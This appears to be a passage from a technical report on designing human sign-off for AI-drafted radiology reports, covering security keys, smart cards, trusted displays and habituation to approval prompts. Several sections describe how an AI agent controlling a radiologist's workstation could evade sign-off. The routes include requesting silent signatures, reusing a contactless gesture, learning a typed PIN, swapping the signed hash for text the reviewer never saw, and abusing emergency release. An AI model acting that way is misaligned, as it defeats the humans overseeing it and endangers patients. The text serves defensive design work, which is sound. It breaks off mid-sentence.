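Automatic release bypasses sign-off when the reviewer is most overloaded. Suppose sixty drafts reach one radiologist at once and the system releases each after thirty minutes. At the Northwestern average of 160 seconds per study, she can finish eleven in that time, and the other forty-nine go out unsigned. Anyone who can flood her worklist can also get an unread report released this way.

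For urgent work, it is usually better to escalate the report and keep the hold in place. The system might remind the named reviewer after ten minutes, offer the report to a second radiologist after twenty and phone the department's duty lead after thirty. Each new reviewer needs the authority to sign that kind of report, and the system has to record the change of reviewer before `release` will accept the new signature. If two radiologists approve at almost the same moment, the transaction allows only one release.

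Time limits work better on approvals than on drafts. The ten minutes in the pseudocode start when the radiologist approves, so she can read for as long as she likes. In Caldeira's demonstration, the five minutes start when the server sends its question. This fails closed, but a careful reader who takes six minutes has to start again, which rewards people who answer quickly. If a hospital lets old drafts expire, it must put the study back on a worklist so that somebody still reads the X-ray.

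### Emergency release

Waiting for sign-off is sometimes more dangerous than acting on an unchecked draft. For example, a patient may be deteriorating at night when no radiologist answers, and the emergency physician can see that a draft exists. If the system offers no legitimate way to read the draft, staff will find a workaround, such as a shared password, and leave no record of what they did.

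An emergency release should be a separate function of the release service. The physician logs in with her own account, states why she cannot wait and receives the draft under a heading such as "AI draft, not reviewed by a radiologist". The heading has to be part of the text on every page, since a coloured banner disappears when somebody prints or copies the report. The system marks the report "preliminary" and records who released it, when and why. The log should record that the physician accepted the risk of using the draft, and keep this separate from a radiologist's signature.

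The report then goes to the top of a radiologist's worklist with a deadline. She reviews the images as usual and signs a final version. The American College of Radiology's guidance on preliminary reports applies to the emergency text too, so the department has to archive that text and tell the treating team if the final version differs significantly.

The AI's account must have no access to the emergency release function, or the AI could enter a plausible reason and release its own draft. Managers also need to track how often people use the function. Two emergency releases a month may reflect real emergencies, but two hundred are a sign that the department has too few radiologists at night and that staff are using unchecked drafts to make up for it.

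### Requiring two approvers

Some organisations want two people to approve the riskiest actions. Ou describes a common arrangement for AI agents in which low-risk actions go ahead automatically and irreversible ones need approval from a person, or sometimes several. In the algorithm above, `release` would check for two unused approvals with the same hash. These must come from different people, not just different accounts, since one person may have two accounts. If the second reviewer corrects a word, the first approval lapses and the report must go back to the first reviewer.

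The safety a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers judge independently. Suppose each reviewer alone would catch 70% of faulty drafts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$ of faulty drafts, so together they catch 91%. If the second reviewer sees the first signature and just adds her own, the pair still catches 70%, and the report waits longer. The system can encourage independence by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has made hers, but both reviewers still start from the same AI draft and may overlook the same omission.

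Requiring two approvers protects better against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because one person cannot release a report alone. But the delay and extra work would be hard to justify for routine chest X-rays.

### Laboratories release by default

Many clinical laboratories use the opposite design. In autoverification, software releases every test result that passes a set of rules and holds only the exceptions for a person. The rules typically check that the instrument reported no fault, recent control samples gave their known values, and the result lies within set limits and has not changed implausibly since the patient's last test. A potassium result of 4.1 millimoles per litre, after 4.3 the day before, would go straight to the physician, but a result of 7.2 would wait for a technologist because it could reflect a dangerous condition or a damaged sample.

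*Design and evaluation of a LIS based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports that 78.86% of samples for blood-clotting tests passed automatically, which would leave staff about 211 of every 1,000 to review. The time to deliver results fell from 126 to 101 minutes. These figures don't measure how many wrong results got through. The share that passes depends on the tests and on how strictly a laboratory sets its limits.

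Autoverification releases most results without human review, but it can fail closed if a result must pass every rule before release. A missing value or a broken connection then sends the result to a technologist.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar scheme for AI agents, called the "Approval Gate". It first blocks forbidden actions, then automatically allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. It is meant to prompt people less often, so that they are less likely to approve requests out of habit. A hospital might be tempted to treat AI drafts the same way and release the normal ones unread.

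But a laboratory rule uses a number measured by an instrument, and control samples show whether the instrument is working. A rule applied to an AI draft can check only what the AI has written. A rule that held every draft reporting a pneumothorax and released the normal-looking ones would have released the eight Northwestern drafts that reported no significant pneumothorax in cases the software should have flagged. To catch them, the hospital would need a check that examines the image independently, and would have to measure how often that check fails.

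ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for medical laboratories, lets laboratories release results automatically but requires them to specify and approve the criteria, validate them before use, review them regularly and verify them again after any system change that might affect them. Staff must be able to see which results the system selected for manual review and, where appropriate, who reviewed them and when. The laboratory also needs a procedure for quickly suspending automated selection, review, release and reporting.

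A laboratory might need to suspend automated release after a bad batch of reagent or a faulty software update. The off switch has to send every new result to the technologists' queue, and the laboratory needs enough people to review them. If 79% of results normally pass automatically, suspension multiplies the number needing manual review by almost five. Managers have to decide in advance which tests technologists will review first and whom they can call in to help.

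## Signing with a physical device

The release service can require the reviewer to touch a security key to sign a report. An AI agent that has taken over the reviewer's open session can't touch the key, so it can't approve its own draft.

Security keys are small USB or contactless devices that people mostly use to log in to websites. Browsers communicate with them through WebAuthn, a standard whose third version W3C published in August 2026 as *Web Authentication* (2026). The Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP), a companion standard from the FIDO Alliance (2026), governs the messages between the computer and the key. A release service can collect sign-offs with the same procedure that websites use for logins.

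### One approval, step by step

The radiologist first has to register her security key. The device creates a key pair for the hospital's web domain and sends the hospital the public key. W3C expects the private key never to be revealed to anyone else, "not even to the owner of the authenticator" (its term for the device). Someone at the hospital has to check her identity during registration, because if a thief registers a device under her name, every signature from it will verify as hers.

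She can then approve a report as follows:

1. She opens the report and clicks "Approve". The release service generates a random number, called the challenge, and stores it with the report's number and hash.
2. Her browser combines the challenge with the address of the page that requested the signature. It hashes the result and sends the hash to the device along with the hospital's domain.
3. She types her PIN if the service requires one. The device flashes a light and waits for her touch. CTAP requires it to wait at least ten seconds and calls thirty reasonable.
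4. The device puts together 37 bytes of its own data: a hash of the domain (32 bytes), a set of yes-or-no flags (1 byte) and a counter (4 bytes). It signs these together with the hash from the browser.
5. The browser returns the signature, and the release service verifies it.

If $a$ is the device's data, $c$ the data from the browser and $\|$ means "followed by", the signature is

$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{priv},\; a \,\|\, H(c)).$$

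The service compares the challenge with the one it issued, so nobody can reuse an old signature. It then checks the page address to reject signatures made on a fake copy of the reporting system. After that, it checks the flags and the signature itself. If the counter has not gone up since the last signature, someone may have cloned the device, although W3C warns that a malfunction or messages arriving out of order can also cause this. The report stays on hold if a required check fails.

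This signature covers the challenge, and only the service's database connects the challenge to the report. Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing*, a guide from the maker of YubiKey security keys, suggests replacing the random challenge with a hash of the file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that file. But an unchanged report always has the same hash, so an old signature would pass again. The service can avoid this by hashing the report's hash together with a fresh random number and using the result as the challenge. The signature still can't show whether the radiologist's screen displayed the same text.

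### What a touch proves and what a PIN adds

W3C defines a test of user presence as a simple gesture, typically a touch, that gives a yes-or-no result. It proves that someone interacted with the device, but that person could be a colleague or a cleaner rather than the intended signer.

In user verification, the device itself authorises the use of a key, for example after a PIN or a fingerprint. This is meant to distinguish one user from another, but W3C notes that it does not identify the user to the service. Two signatures with verification show that the same "user" made both, but three radiologists who know the PIN for one device count as one user under the standard. The name on the sign-off comes from the hospital's check at registration.

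The device reports both results in its flags, and the signature protects them against tampering. The FIDO Alliance gives a meaning to each combination:

| Presence | Verification | Meaning in CTAP | What the release service can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent authentication | The computer could reach the device |
| Yes | No | Presence only | Someone touched or presented the device |
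| No | Yes | Verification only | A person or a program supplied the PIN |
| Yes | Yes | Both | Someone touched or presented the device, and the PIN or fingerprint matched |

Computers legitimately use silent signatures, which require no touch, to find out which of several plugged-in security keys holds the right credential. An agent in control of the computer could request a silent signature on the hospital's real challenge and receive one that passes the mathematical check. Only the presence flag would show that nobody had touched the device. W3C requires services to check this flag, but a developer who writes her own verification code might forget, and the agent could then sign reports even if every radiologist had a device.

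By default, WebAuthn requests verification if the device supports it but doesn't require it. W3C tells services to ignore the verification flag unless they have set verification to "required". A hospital that keeps the default will therefore accept a touch from anyone who finds the device in a workstation.

CTAP does not usually count a PIN typed on the computer as evidence of presence. An agent that can read keyboard input can learn the PIN and enter it later. A fingerprint sensor built into the device avoids this problem, because one touch both shows presence and verifies the user, and the fingerprint never passes through the computer.

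The rules are looser for contactless devices and cards without a button. Placing one on a reader counts as the user's gesture, and the device can use that gesture for up to two minutes. If the radiologist puts her card on the reader, begins to type her PIN and then answers the telephone, an agent that has learned the PIN can use her gesture to sign another report. After that signature, she has to take the card off the reader and put it back before it can report presence again.

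That limit follows from a useful rule in CTAP. Once a device has made a signature that required presence, it clears its record of both the touch and the PIN. Sixty reports therefore need sixty touches and, if the service requires verification, sixty PIN entries or fingerprints. Reporting software could keep the PIN in memory and enter it for her, but it could not supply the touches. (Whether she still thinks about the sixtieth touch is a separate problem.)

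Neither flag records consent. W3C defines consent as agreement with a request, which "encompasses reading and understanding prompts". It describes a gesture only as a common way of indicating consent. A device with no screen flashes the same light for every request, so if an agent sends its request just before the radiologist sends hers, her touch may approve the wrong report. Even when a device has a screen, CTAP calls for it to show only the domain name, which is the same for every report in the hospital.

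### Some "devices" are software

WebAuthn allows an authenticator to be a program, and a cloud account may copy a user's private keys between her phone and laptop. These keys, often marketed as synced passkeys, are convenient for logging in but weaken the interlock for sign-off, because an agent that takes over the computer may also control the program that reports the user's touch.

The release service can screen signing devices at registration. A device can supply an attestation, which is a statement that identifies its model and is signed with a key from its maker. Without one, the service can't verify the model. A separate flag shows whether a credential may ever be backed up to other devices, and W3C makes this property permanent. A hospital that wants a hardware-level interlock should accept only attested models that it has approved, with credentials that can't be copied.

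### What changed in 2026

CTAP 2.3, published in February, changed little for sign-off. The standards blog "self issued" lists no breaking changes from version 2.2. The new version adds a Bluetooth option for sessions that start with a QR code and lets a device signal to the computer that a reset needs a long touch. It also clarifies when placing a card on a reader counts as the user being present.

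An ordinary WebAuthn signature covers the browser's data and the device's data, so anyone who checks it later needs both. A proposed signing extension would let the device sign only the message. Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* describes a preview version in the company's latest YubiKeys, `previewSign`, which uses a separate key that cannot be used to log in. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the user touches the device once to set up the signing keys and again for each signature, and standard cryptographic software can verify the result without a YubiKey. Yubico's suggested uses include medical records, treatment confirmation and approval of AI agents' actions.

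A report signed this way is easier to check years later, but the signature no longer contains the presence and verification flags. According to Yubico's developer documentation, an application chooses the presence and verification policy when it creates the signing key. The release service therefore has to confirm at registration that the key requires both a touch and verification. Lundberg (2024), in *Add "sign" extension*, listed "possibly unattended" signing among the reasons for the original proposal. This is useful for a server that signs software updates. But if a hospital mistakenly registered a key that allows unattended signing for a radiologist, signatures made without her touch would look the same as those made with it.

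The preview also includes a method for deriving many public keys from one device so that outsiders cannot link them. This protects someone who shows a digital identity card to several shops. A hospital, however, has to connect every signature to a named radiologist, so it would need to record which derived keys belong to each radiologist.

The extension is not ready for clinical use. Yubico expects it to change. Yubico's devices certified under FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, still run older firmware that lacks the extension. *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026) reported in September that no stable browser supported it. Yubico directs developers who need signing in production to the smart-card function already on its keys.

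*Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) covers an approval flow that Yubico announced in March 2026 with IBM and the login company Auth0. A post co-authored by IBM Consulting's Naveen Kaul explains how it works. An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether it is risky enough to need a person's approval. If so, Auth0 uses a standard called CIBA to send the responsible person a request through a separate channel. The person reads the request, which describes the action (for example, "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X"), and taps their YubiKey to approve it.

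The separate channel has an advantage over a dialog in the agent's own application because the agent does not draw the screen the approver sees. But the policy engine sends only some actions to a person, so a hospital that requires sign-off would have to configure it to send every report. The flow is also an interlock only if the agent lacks the access rights to carry out the action itself. Kaul writes that the tap ties the approval to a specific verified identity, but under W3C's definitions a tap shows only that someone is present, so the system would also have to require a PIN or fingerprint.

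### Smart cards and modules with several key holders

A smart card is a plastic card with a chip that stores a private key and signs after the holder enters a PIN. Many organisations already issue them as staff passes. It matters how long one PIN entry lasts. The US government's PIV cards require the PIN immediately before each use of the digital signature key. Other cards stay unlocked until someone removes them from the reader, and software on the computer can request any number of signatures in the meantime.

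A hardware security module does a similar job for a whole organisation. It is a tamper-resistant unit, usually in a server room, that signs at the request of authorised programs. Its keys are hard to copy, but by default it doesn't require a person to touch anything before it signs. If the AI's account is allowed to send it requests, the module will sign the AI's drafts.

Organisations can require several key holders to act together. Suppose a hospital gives cards to its head of radiology, its security officer and its medical director, and any two of these people must approve a change to the list of registered signing devices. A single dishonest administrator then cannot register a device in a radiologist's name.

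Why two of three, when a rule requiring both of two holders would also stop a lone administrator? The answer is availability. If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, both of two holders are reachable $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the time. At least two of three are reachable

$$3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 + 0.9^3 = 97.2\%$$

of the time. The extra card costs some security. If a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining any one card with its PIN, the chance of obtaining both of two is 0.01%, while the chance of obtaining at least two of three is about 0.03%. Either is far better than the 1% risk with a single card.

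A module can enforce the rule by counting approvals. It can also split a secret so that no single card contains it, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). For example, a module can hide the secret 5 in the line $f(x) = 5 + 3x$, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The three cards store $f(1) = 8$, $f(2) = 11$ and $f(3) = 14$. Any two points determine the line. The holders of the first two cards can work out that it rises by 3 at each step, so the secret, which is the line's value at zero, is $8 - 3 = 5$. Someone with only one card learns nothing, because for each of the 17 possible secrets there is a line through that point. Real systems use far larger numbers.

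In some systems, the key holders only unlock the module, which then signs whatever authorised programs send until someone locks it again. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, does this for the key at the top of the domain name system. It usually holds four ceremonies a year, each attended by at least three of seven card holders and producing signatures for about three months. This works for a short list of keys that everyone present can inspect. With medical reports, however, two people who unlock the module in the morning haven't approved the drafts it signs later that day. If they are to act as reviewers, the module has to require a separate approval for each report's hash.

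### US prescriptions for controlled drugs

The US Drug Enforcement Administration has regulated electronic prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs since 2010, under Part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A nurse or assistant may fill in the prescription, much as an AI drafts a report, but only the physician may sign it, and the software must not transmit it until she has signed.

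To sign, the prescriber needs two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she is, such as a fingerprint; and something she has, a device separate from the computer she is using. The software must display the patient, drug, strength, quantity and directions, along with a notice that completing the authentication is her legal signature, and keep all of this on the screen while she authenticates. The rule therefore has her authenticate with the prescription in front of her, whereas she could type a password at the start of a shift, hours before approving the prescription.

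Part 1311 also requires the physician to keep sole possession of her device and to report its loss within one business day of discovering it. Two people must be involved in giving a prescriber access to the signing function, and one of them must be a registered prescriber who confirms the change with her own two authentication factors.

The rule is in two ways weaker than requiring a touch on a signing device for each report. First, a physician may sign with a password and a fingerprint, without carrying a device. The prescribing software can then apply the digital signature with its own key, and the hospital has to trust it to do so only after both checks. Second, one authentication can cover several prescriptions if they are all for the same patient. This limit keeps the batch small enough to fit on a screen and stops the physician from signing a whole clinic's prescriptions at once.

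### Germany's health professional card

German physicians sign electronic prescriptions, sick notes and letters with a smart card, the *elektronischer Heilberufsausweis*. Its signatures are "qualified" under European law, which generally gives them the same legal effect as handwriting. The card has three modes of use:

| Mode | What the physician does | What one PIN entry covers |
|---|---|---|
| Single signature | Enters the PIN for each document | One document |
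| Batch signature | Selects several documents and enters the PIN | The selected documents |
| Comfort signature | Enters the PIN once and leaves the card in the reader | Up to 250 signatures within 24 hours |

The agency that runs Germany's digital health network, gematik, sets the limits on the comfort signature, and a practice can set lower ones. During the session, the physician signs a document by clicking in the practice software, which passes the document to the card without asking for the PIN again.

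If a PIN takes five seconds to enter, a physician who signs 120 documents a day spends ten minutes a day entering PINs in single mode and five seconds in comfort mode. Single mode also interrupts the physician 120 times, often with a patient in the room. A rule that didn't account for this burden would encourage people to write the PIN on the reader or hand the card to an assistant.

In comfort mode, later signatures prove less than the first. The first shows that someone who knew the PIN unlocked the card. A later one shows only that someone unlocked it within the past day and that the practice software then requested a signature. Nothing in it distinguishes the physician's click from a click by a colleague at her unlocked computer or by an AI agent controlling her screen. The card still protects the private key from theft, but the practice's software and login rules have to protect each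 sign-off. For AI-drafted reports, this mode removes most of the benefit of adding a signing device to a release service.

In batch mode, the physician enters her PIN at the moment of signing, so an agent can't sign after she leaves. But one PIN entry approves every document on the list, whether or not she has opened it.

A hospital can save most of the signing time and still require presence. If the device has a fingerprint sensor, the radiologist can provide both presence and verification with one touch per report. Each touch takes about a second, or two minutes a day for 120 reports. A hospital that keeps the smart card could require the radiologist to touch a separate security key for each report during a comfort session and set the release service to reject any report without that touch.

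### Stopping the computer does not hold the report

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (James Petrie, 2025) proposes hardware authorisation for AI chips, using thousands of small security blocks spread through each chip's circuits. The blocks use public-key cryptography to check that a licence to operate is genuine, and random numbers to stop anyone from reusing an old one. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops working. The large number of blocks is meant to defeat an attacker who opens the chip and tries to disable them one by one.

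The exchange resembles a security-key approval, since in both cases a device checks a fresh signature before something can proceed. Unlike a radiologist's signature, however, the chip's licence controls computation and not the release of reports. If the licence runs out after the drafting AI has written sixty reports, the chip stops, but the drafts are already in a database on another machine, and any account with permission to send them can still do so.

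A licence also covers too much work to replace sign-off. At the Northwestern median of three seconds per draft, a chip running continuously can produce 1,200 drafts in an authorised hour, and whoever grants the hour has read none of them. The chip can't distinguish a finished report from any other calculation, so it has no natural point at which to stop for review.

Withholding a signature holds only one report. The AI keeps running and can still fill the worklist with drafts or misuse any other access it has. A hospital that finds its drafting model reporting nonexistent fractures needs to shut the model down as well as hold its reports. The release service should also cancel any unused approvals for that model's drafts. Radiologists can then recheck the images, starting with those of patients whose reports have already gone out.

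## Tying the signature to the text that was read

A security key without a screen signs whatever hash the computer sends it. The radiologist touches the key without seeing the hash, and she could not tell which text it came from by looking at it. Her signature is informed only if the hash was computed from the text she read, and the touch-and-sign procedure does not check this.

### One missing word

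A patient has fallen on his left wrist, and the AI drafts "No fracture of the left wrist." Call this text $m_1$. The radiologist agrees and signs it, which produces the signature $s_1 = \text{Sign}(k_{priv}, H(m_1))$. Before release, a faulty formatting program drops the first word and leaves $m_2$, "Fracture of the left wrist." The two texts have different hashes, so the old signature fails on the new text:

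$$\text{Verify}(k_{pub}, H(m_1), s_1) = \text{valid}, \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{pub}, H(m_2), s_1) = \text{invalid}.$$

The report stays on hold, as it should.

Now suppose the program drops the word before she signs. The release service holds $m_2$, but her reporting software still displays an old copy of $m_1$. She reads "No fracture", clicks "Approve" and touches the key, while the software submits the hash of $m_2$. The new signature is valid for $m_2$, every check passes, and the emergency physician puts an unbroken wrist in plaster. An AI agent in control of her workstation could cause the same mismatch deliberately. A longer key or a stronger hash would not prevent this, because her screen shows a different text from the one she is signing.

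*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) analyses human approval on a computer that an AI agent has taken over. A button press carries only one bit of information, so it can show the service that the person agreed, but not which message they agreed to. An ordinary security key therefore fails the paper's test for secure approval, however well it protects the private key.

### A screen on the signing device

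The most direct remedy is a trusted display, a screen that an attacker cannot draw on or imitate. The signing device receives the text itself, displays it, computes its hash and signs after the user presses a button. An agent can still send the device the wrong text, but the radiologist will see that text, for example "Fracture of the left wrist", before she presses the button. Some hardware wallets, which hold cryptocurrency keys, have such a screen.

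Google (2018) brought the idea to ordinary phones with Android Protected Confirmation, which launched with Android 9, first on the Pixel 3. Google saw a use for it in phones that control insulin pumps. When an app asks for confirmation, a small program takes over the screen, displays a short text and waits for the user to confirm. This program runs in the trusted execution environment, a protected area of the phone's processor that is separate from Android. Once the user confirms, the phone signs a message that includes the displayed text, and the server compares that text with the expected text. Google says the approval is reliable even if an attacker controls the kernel, the core of the operating system.

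Google's *Protected Confirmation implementation* describes a prompt that ignores all input for at least one second, so that a tap meant for another app doesn't approve it. If the text doesn't fit on the screen, the phone cancels the request instead of cutting the text short.

The feature never spread widely. Phone makers could choose whether to support it, as *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (2023) explains. Google (2023) announced a pilot in which customers of the Swiss bank UBS would use it to confirm payments on Pixel phones, but Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una proteccion de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported a few months later that Google was considering withdrawing it.

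The current status of Android Protected Confirmation is unclear. A change to Android's code, copied in OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, marked the feature for withdrawal. Each phone maker had to maintain its own screen code inside the protected area, which was expensive, and few app developers used the feature. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* reversed such a change, describing it as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Google's developer reference page *ConfirmationPrompt*, updated in February 2026, has no withdrawal notice, yet Breckenridge and colleagues described the feature as deprecated in October. A hospital can learn from the design but shouldn't build a new sign-off system on it.

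### A second channel

The release service can also send the report straight to a second device, such as a tablet, that the radiologist's workstation doesn't control. She reads and approves the text there. If the workstation displays "No fracture" and the tablet displays "Fracture", she has a chance to notice the difference. This works only if she reads the tablet's version, since that is the one she signs.

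The second device needs protection too. Breckenridge and colleagues built a phone app, Countersign, that displays a request and signs it after a fingerprint or face scan. Because Android controls the phone's screen, the app blocks other apps from drawing over the request, and the server checks that the phone is running an unmodified system. Apple offers no equivalent check for iPhones, so security there depends on nobody having tampered with the operating system. Text messages and emails make poor second channels because attackers can forge the sender, and an agent with access to the inbox can read any code that arrives.

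A hospital could avoid many of these risks by using a tablet that runs only the approval app and no AI agent. A tablet's screen is also large enough to show a whole report, although the radiologist would have to do her final reading on it.

### A code computed from the approved details

European payment law has a rule, called dynamic linking, that combines a display with a code that works for only one payment. The chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it.

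The regulation leaves the formula to the provider. One simple version is

$$\text{code} = \text{six digits from } \text{MAC}(k,\ \text{amount} \,\|\, \text{payee} \,\|\, r),$$

where a MAC (message authentication code) is a fingerprint that only someone with the secret key $k$ can compute, and $r$ is a random number for this payment. The customer's phone and the bank both have $k$. Suppose the phone displays "€500 to Jordan" and produces a code from those details. If malware on her laptop changes the payee before the payment reaches the bank, the bank computes its own code from the altered details. The two codes have only a one-in-a-million chance of matching.

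The code would not help if the malware had altered the payment before it reached the phone, because the phone would then produce a valid code for the thief's account. In that case the display protects the customer, because she can see the wrong name on it. Dynamic linking needs both the code and the display, and so would a similar rule for reports. A code for the wrist X-ray could cover the patient, the study and the words "no fracture", but it would protect the report only if the radiologist saw those details on a screen she could trust.

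Dynamic linking still applies, though the EU is replacing the directive that requires it. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote on the new package. Most of its provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Why a report is harder than a payment

Google's developer guide *Android Protected Confirmation* uses the 28-character sample prompt "Ashlyn, send $500 to Jordan?" A prompt must fit on one screen and can be at most 6,144 bytes, including data that the user doesn't see. A ten-page audit paper might have 5,000 words, or about 30,000 characters, which is too long for one prompt.

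People also know which parts of a payment to check. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026), 78% of the 50 cryptocurrency wallet users surveyed said they checked the amount, and 71% said they checked the recipient's address. The European rule protects these two details, but in a report the detail that matters could be in any sentence.

The same difficulty arises when a company sends many payments at once. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and the payees, and someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority pointed out that one file might contain thousands of account numbers. Nobody can check that many on a phone, even though a hash can easily cover them all.

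A small device therefore has to show a summary. For a ten-page CT report, it might display "Chest CT: no sign of cancer" and attach the hash of the full report. The signature covers both, but the radiologist has approved only the words she saw. Google likewise warns developers using Protected Confirmation that the user confirmed only the displayed text, and that the server must never assume the attached data matches it.

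It is safer for the release service to build the summary by a fixed rule, such as copying the report's conclusion word for word, than to leave it to the drafting AI or the radiologist's workstation. The AI may repeat the draft's mistake or omit a sentence that should have worried the radiologist, and an agent in control of the workstation can change a summary written there. When the signature arrives, the service rebuilds the summary from the held report and compares the two versions. Google recommends a similar comparison for its prompts.

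The hospital then knows where the summary came from, but not whether it is adequate. If page seven describes a suspicious spot on the lung but the conclusion omits it, the copied summary will omit it too.

Good summaries help people decide what to sign. In an online experiment, Qin and Duan asked wallet users to accept or reject six simulated requests. Half saw a standard wallet screen, and the others also saw a plain-language summary with a colour-coded risk level. With the summary, correct decisions rose from 67.9% to 84.2%, and the share of users who granted another party unlimited access to their tokens fell from 36.5% to 9.8%. But 17.7% still signed a phishing request, down from 32.7%. The exact figures need some caution because the paper reports 128 participants, while several of its statistical tests imply 103.

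The experiment did not measure what happens when a summary is wrong. One participant worried about this: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

### Sections, fields and changes

A hospital could break the report into sections that fit on the device instead of relying on one summary. The radiologist reads and signs each section, and each signature covers the report's number, the section's position, the total number of sections and the section's text. Without the position and total, a program could swap two sections or drop one, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. If the AI later rewrites one section, only that section needs a new signature.

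Signing section by section shows her every word, but it can hide contradictions between sections. She might read about a fracture in the findings and then, six screens later, read in the conclusion that there is none. She needs to see the whole report at the end and sign its overall hash. The method is also laborious, since sixty such reports would need 720 section signatures in addition to the sixty final ones.

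Key findings can take up much less space on the device as structured fields, such as "Left wrist", "Fracture: absent" and "Dislocation: absent". A missing "no" is easy to overlook in a paragraph, whereas a field has to contain either "present" or "absent". Fields also give the release service definite values to compare with the signature.

But the emergency physician usually reads the paragraph rather than the signed fields. If the field says "absent" and the paragraph describes a fracture, the signature doesn't cover the text the physician reads. The service can prevent this by generating the paragraph from the signed fields, though the wording will be rigid. A form may also have no field for an unexpected finding. A wrist form with fields for fractures and dislocations has no place for a bone tumour, so the radiologist still needs free text and a way to approve it.

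The quickest method is to show only what has changed since the last reviewed version. Changing the text cancels the old approval, but if the AI altered one line of a ten-page report, the radiologist may not need to reread the whole report. The device can show her the old and new wording side by side. To make this safe, the release service has to keep the version she approved, work out the differences itself and check that applying them to the old text produces exactly the new text.

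If the signer only skimmed the earlier version, a list of changes won't show her the mistakes she missed, because that text hasn't changed. New information can also make an unedited sentence wrong. If an older scan arrives and shows that a spot on the lung has doubled in size, "No follow-up needed" may be dangerous, but the list won't include it.

For most reports, showing the complete text on a protected tablet is the better choice. Structured fields are worth adding for a few findings where a mistake would cause immediate harm, and a list of changes can guide a second reading. With any of these methods, the final signature should cover the hash of the whole report.

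### What US drug regulations require

The US Food and Drug Administration has had rules for electronic signatures, 21 CFR Part 11, since 1997. They apply to records the agency requires, such as a drug maker's production records, and do not generally cover a hospital's radiology reports. They are still a useful model because they address both what a signature means and how it is linked to the record.

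Whenever a signed record is displayed or printed, it must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means. The rule's examples of meanings are review, approval, responsibility and authorship. A radiologist who approves an AI draft did not write all of it, so "Reviewed and approved by" describes her part more accurately than "Author". The system should include this meaning in the data she signs, so that nobody can later change "reviewed" to "approved".

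Part 11 also requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can cut out, copy or transfer the signature "by ordinary means" to falsify a record. A digital signature over the report's hash does this well, but Part 11 requires neither that technology nor a trusted display. In the wrist example, the signature on "Fracture of the left wrist" could state its meaning and be firmly linked to the record, even though the radiologist had read "No fracture".

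### Whether the signer read the text

Even a perfect display proves only that the signer was shown the right words. Google's guide claims "very high confidence" that the user has seen the statement and agreed to it, but its implementation rules aim only to give the user a chance to read the message. The compulsory one-second delay is long enough to read about four words at an ordinary speed. Breckenridge and colleagues' security model explicitly excludes the question of whether people understand a request or approve it without looking.

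A reviewer who signs out of habit can therefore pass every check described here. The timestamps reveal this only if she signs too quickly. A 5,000-word report takes about twenty minutes to read, but a signature after twenty minutes is weak evidence that she read it, because she may have spent most of that time on the phone. Even if she read every word, she may have misunderstood the report or failed to compare it with the X-ray.

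## How repeated approval becomes automatic

A radiologist who signs sixty reports in a day clicks the same "Approve" button sixty times, and almost always nothing bad follows. With repetition, she pays less attention to the button. This is habituation, and it differs from tiredness, which would make her less alert to everything. A habituated radiologist may still jump at an unfamiliar alarm while she clicks past a familiar prompt.

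### How attention fades

When a prompt is new, a reviewer has to read it to know what she is approving. After ten or twenty, she recognises it by its shape and its place on the screen, and she knows which button closes it. Reading takes effort and has never yet turned up a problem, so she reads less each time. Eventually she clicks as soon as the prompt appears. If a dangerous request then arrives in the same box, with the same button, she has little reason to read it more carefully.

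In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues showed people repeated computer security warnings during functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision fell steeply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repeats, so habituation can begin after a single exposure. Lower activity doesn't prove that someone will decide badly, though, since recognising a familiar thing may take less work.

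The same group's *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) tested whether behaviour changes too. In one experiment, the researchers used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined but recovered at least partly from one day to the next. In the other, people installed apps on their mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings much less often as the weeks went by, which suggests that overnight breaks alone are not enough to keep people heeding warnings.

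### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

AI coding agents have made this problem much more common, because many of them ask permission before running a command. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment on such prompts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command caused no damage.

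The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

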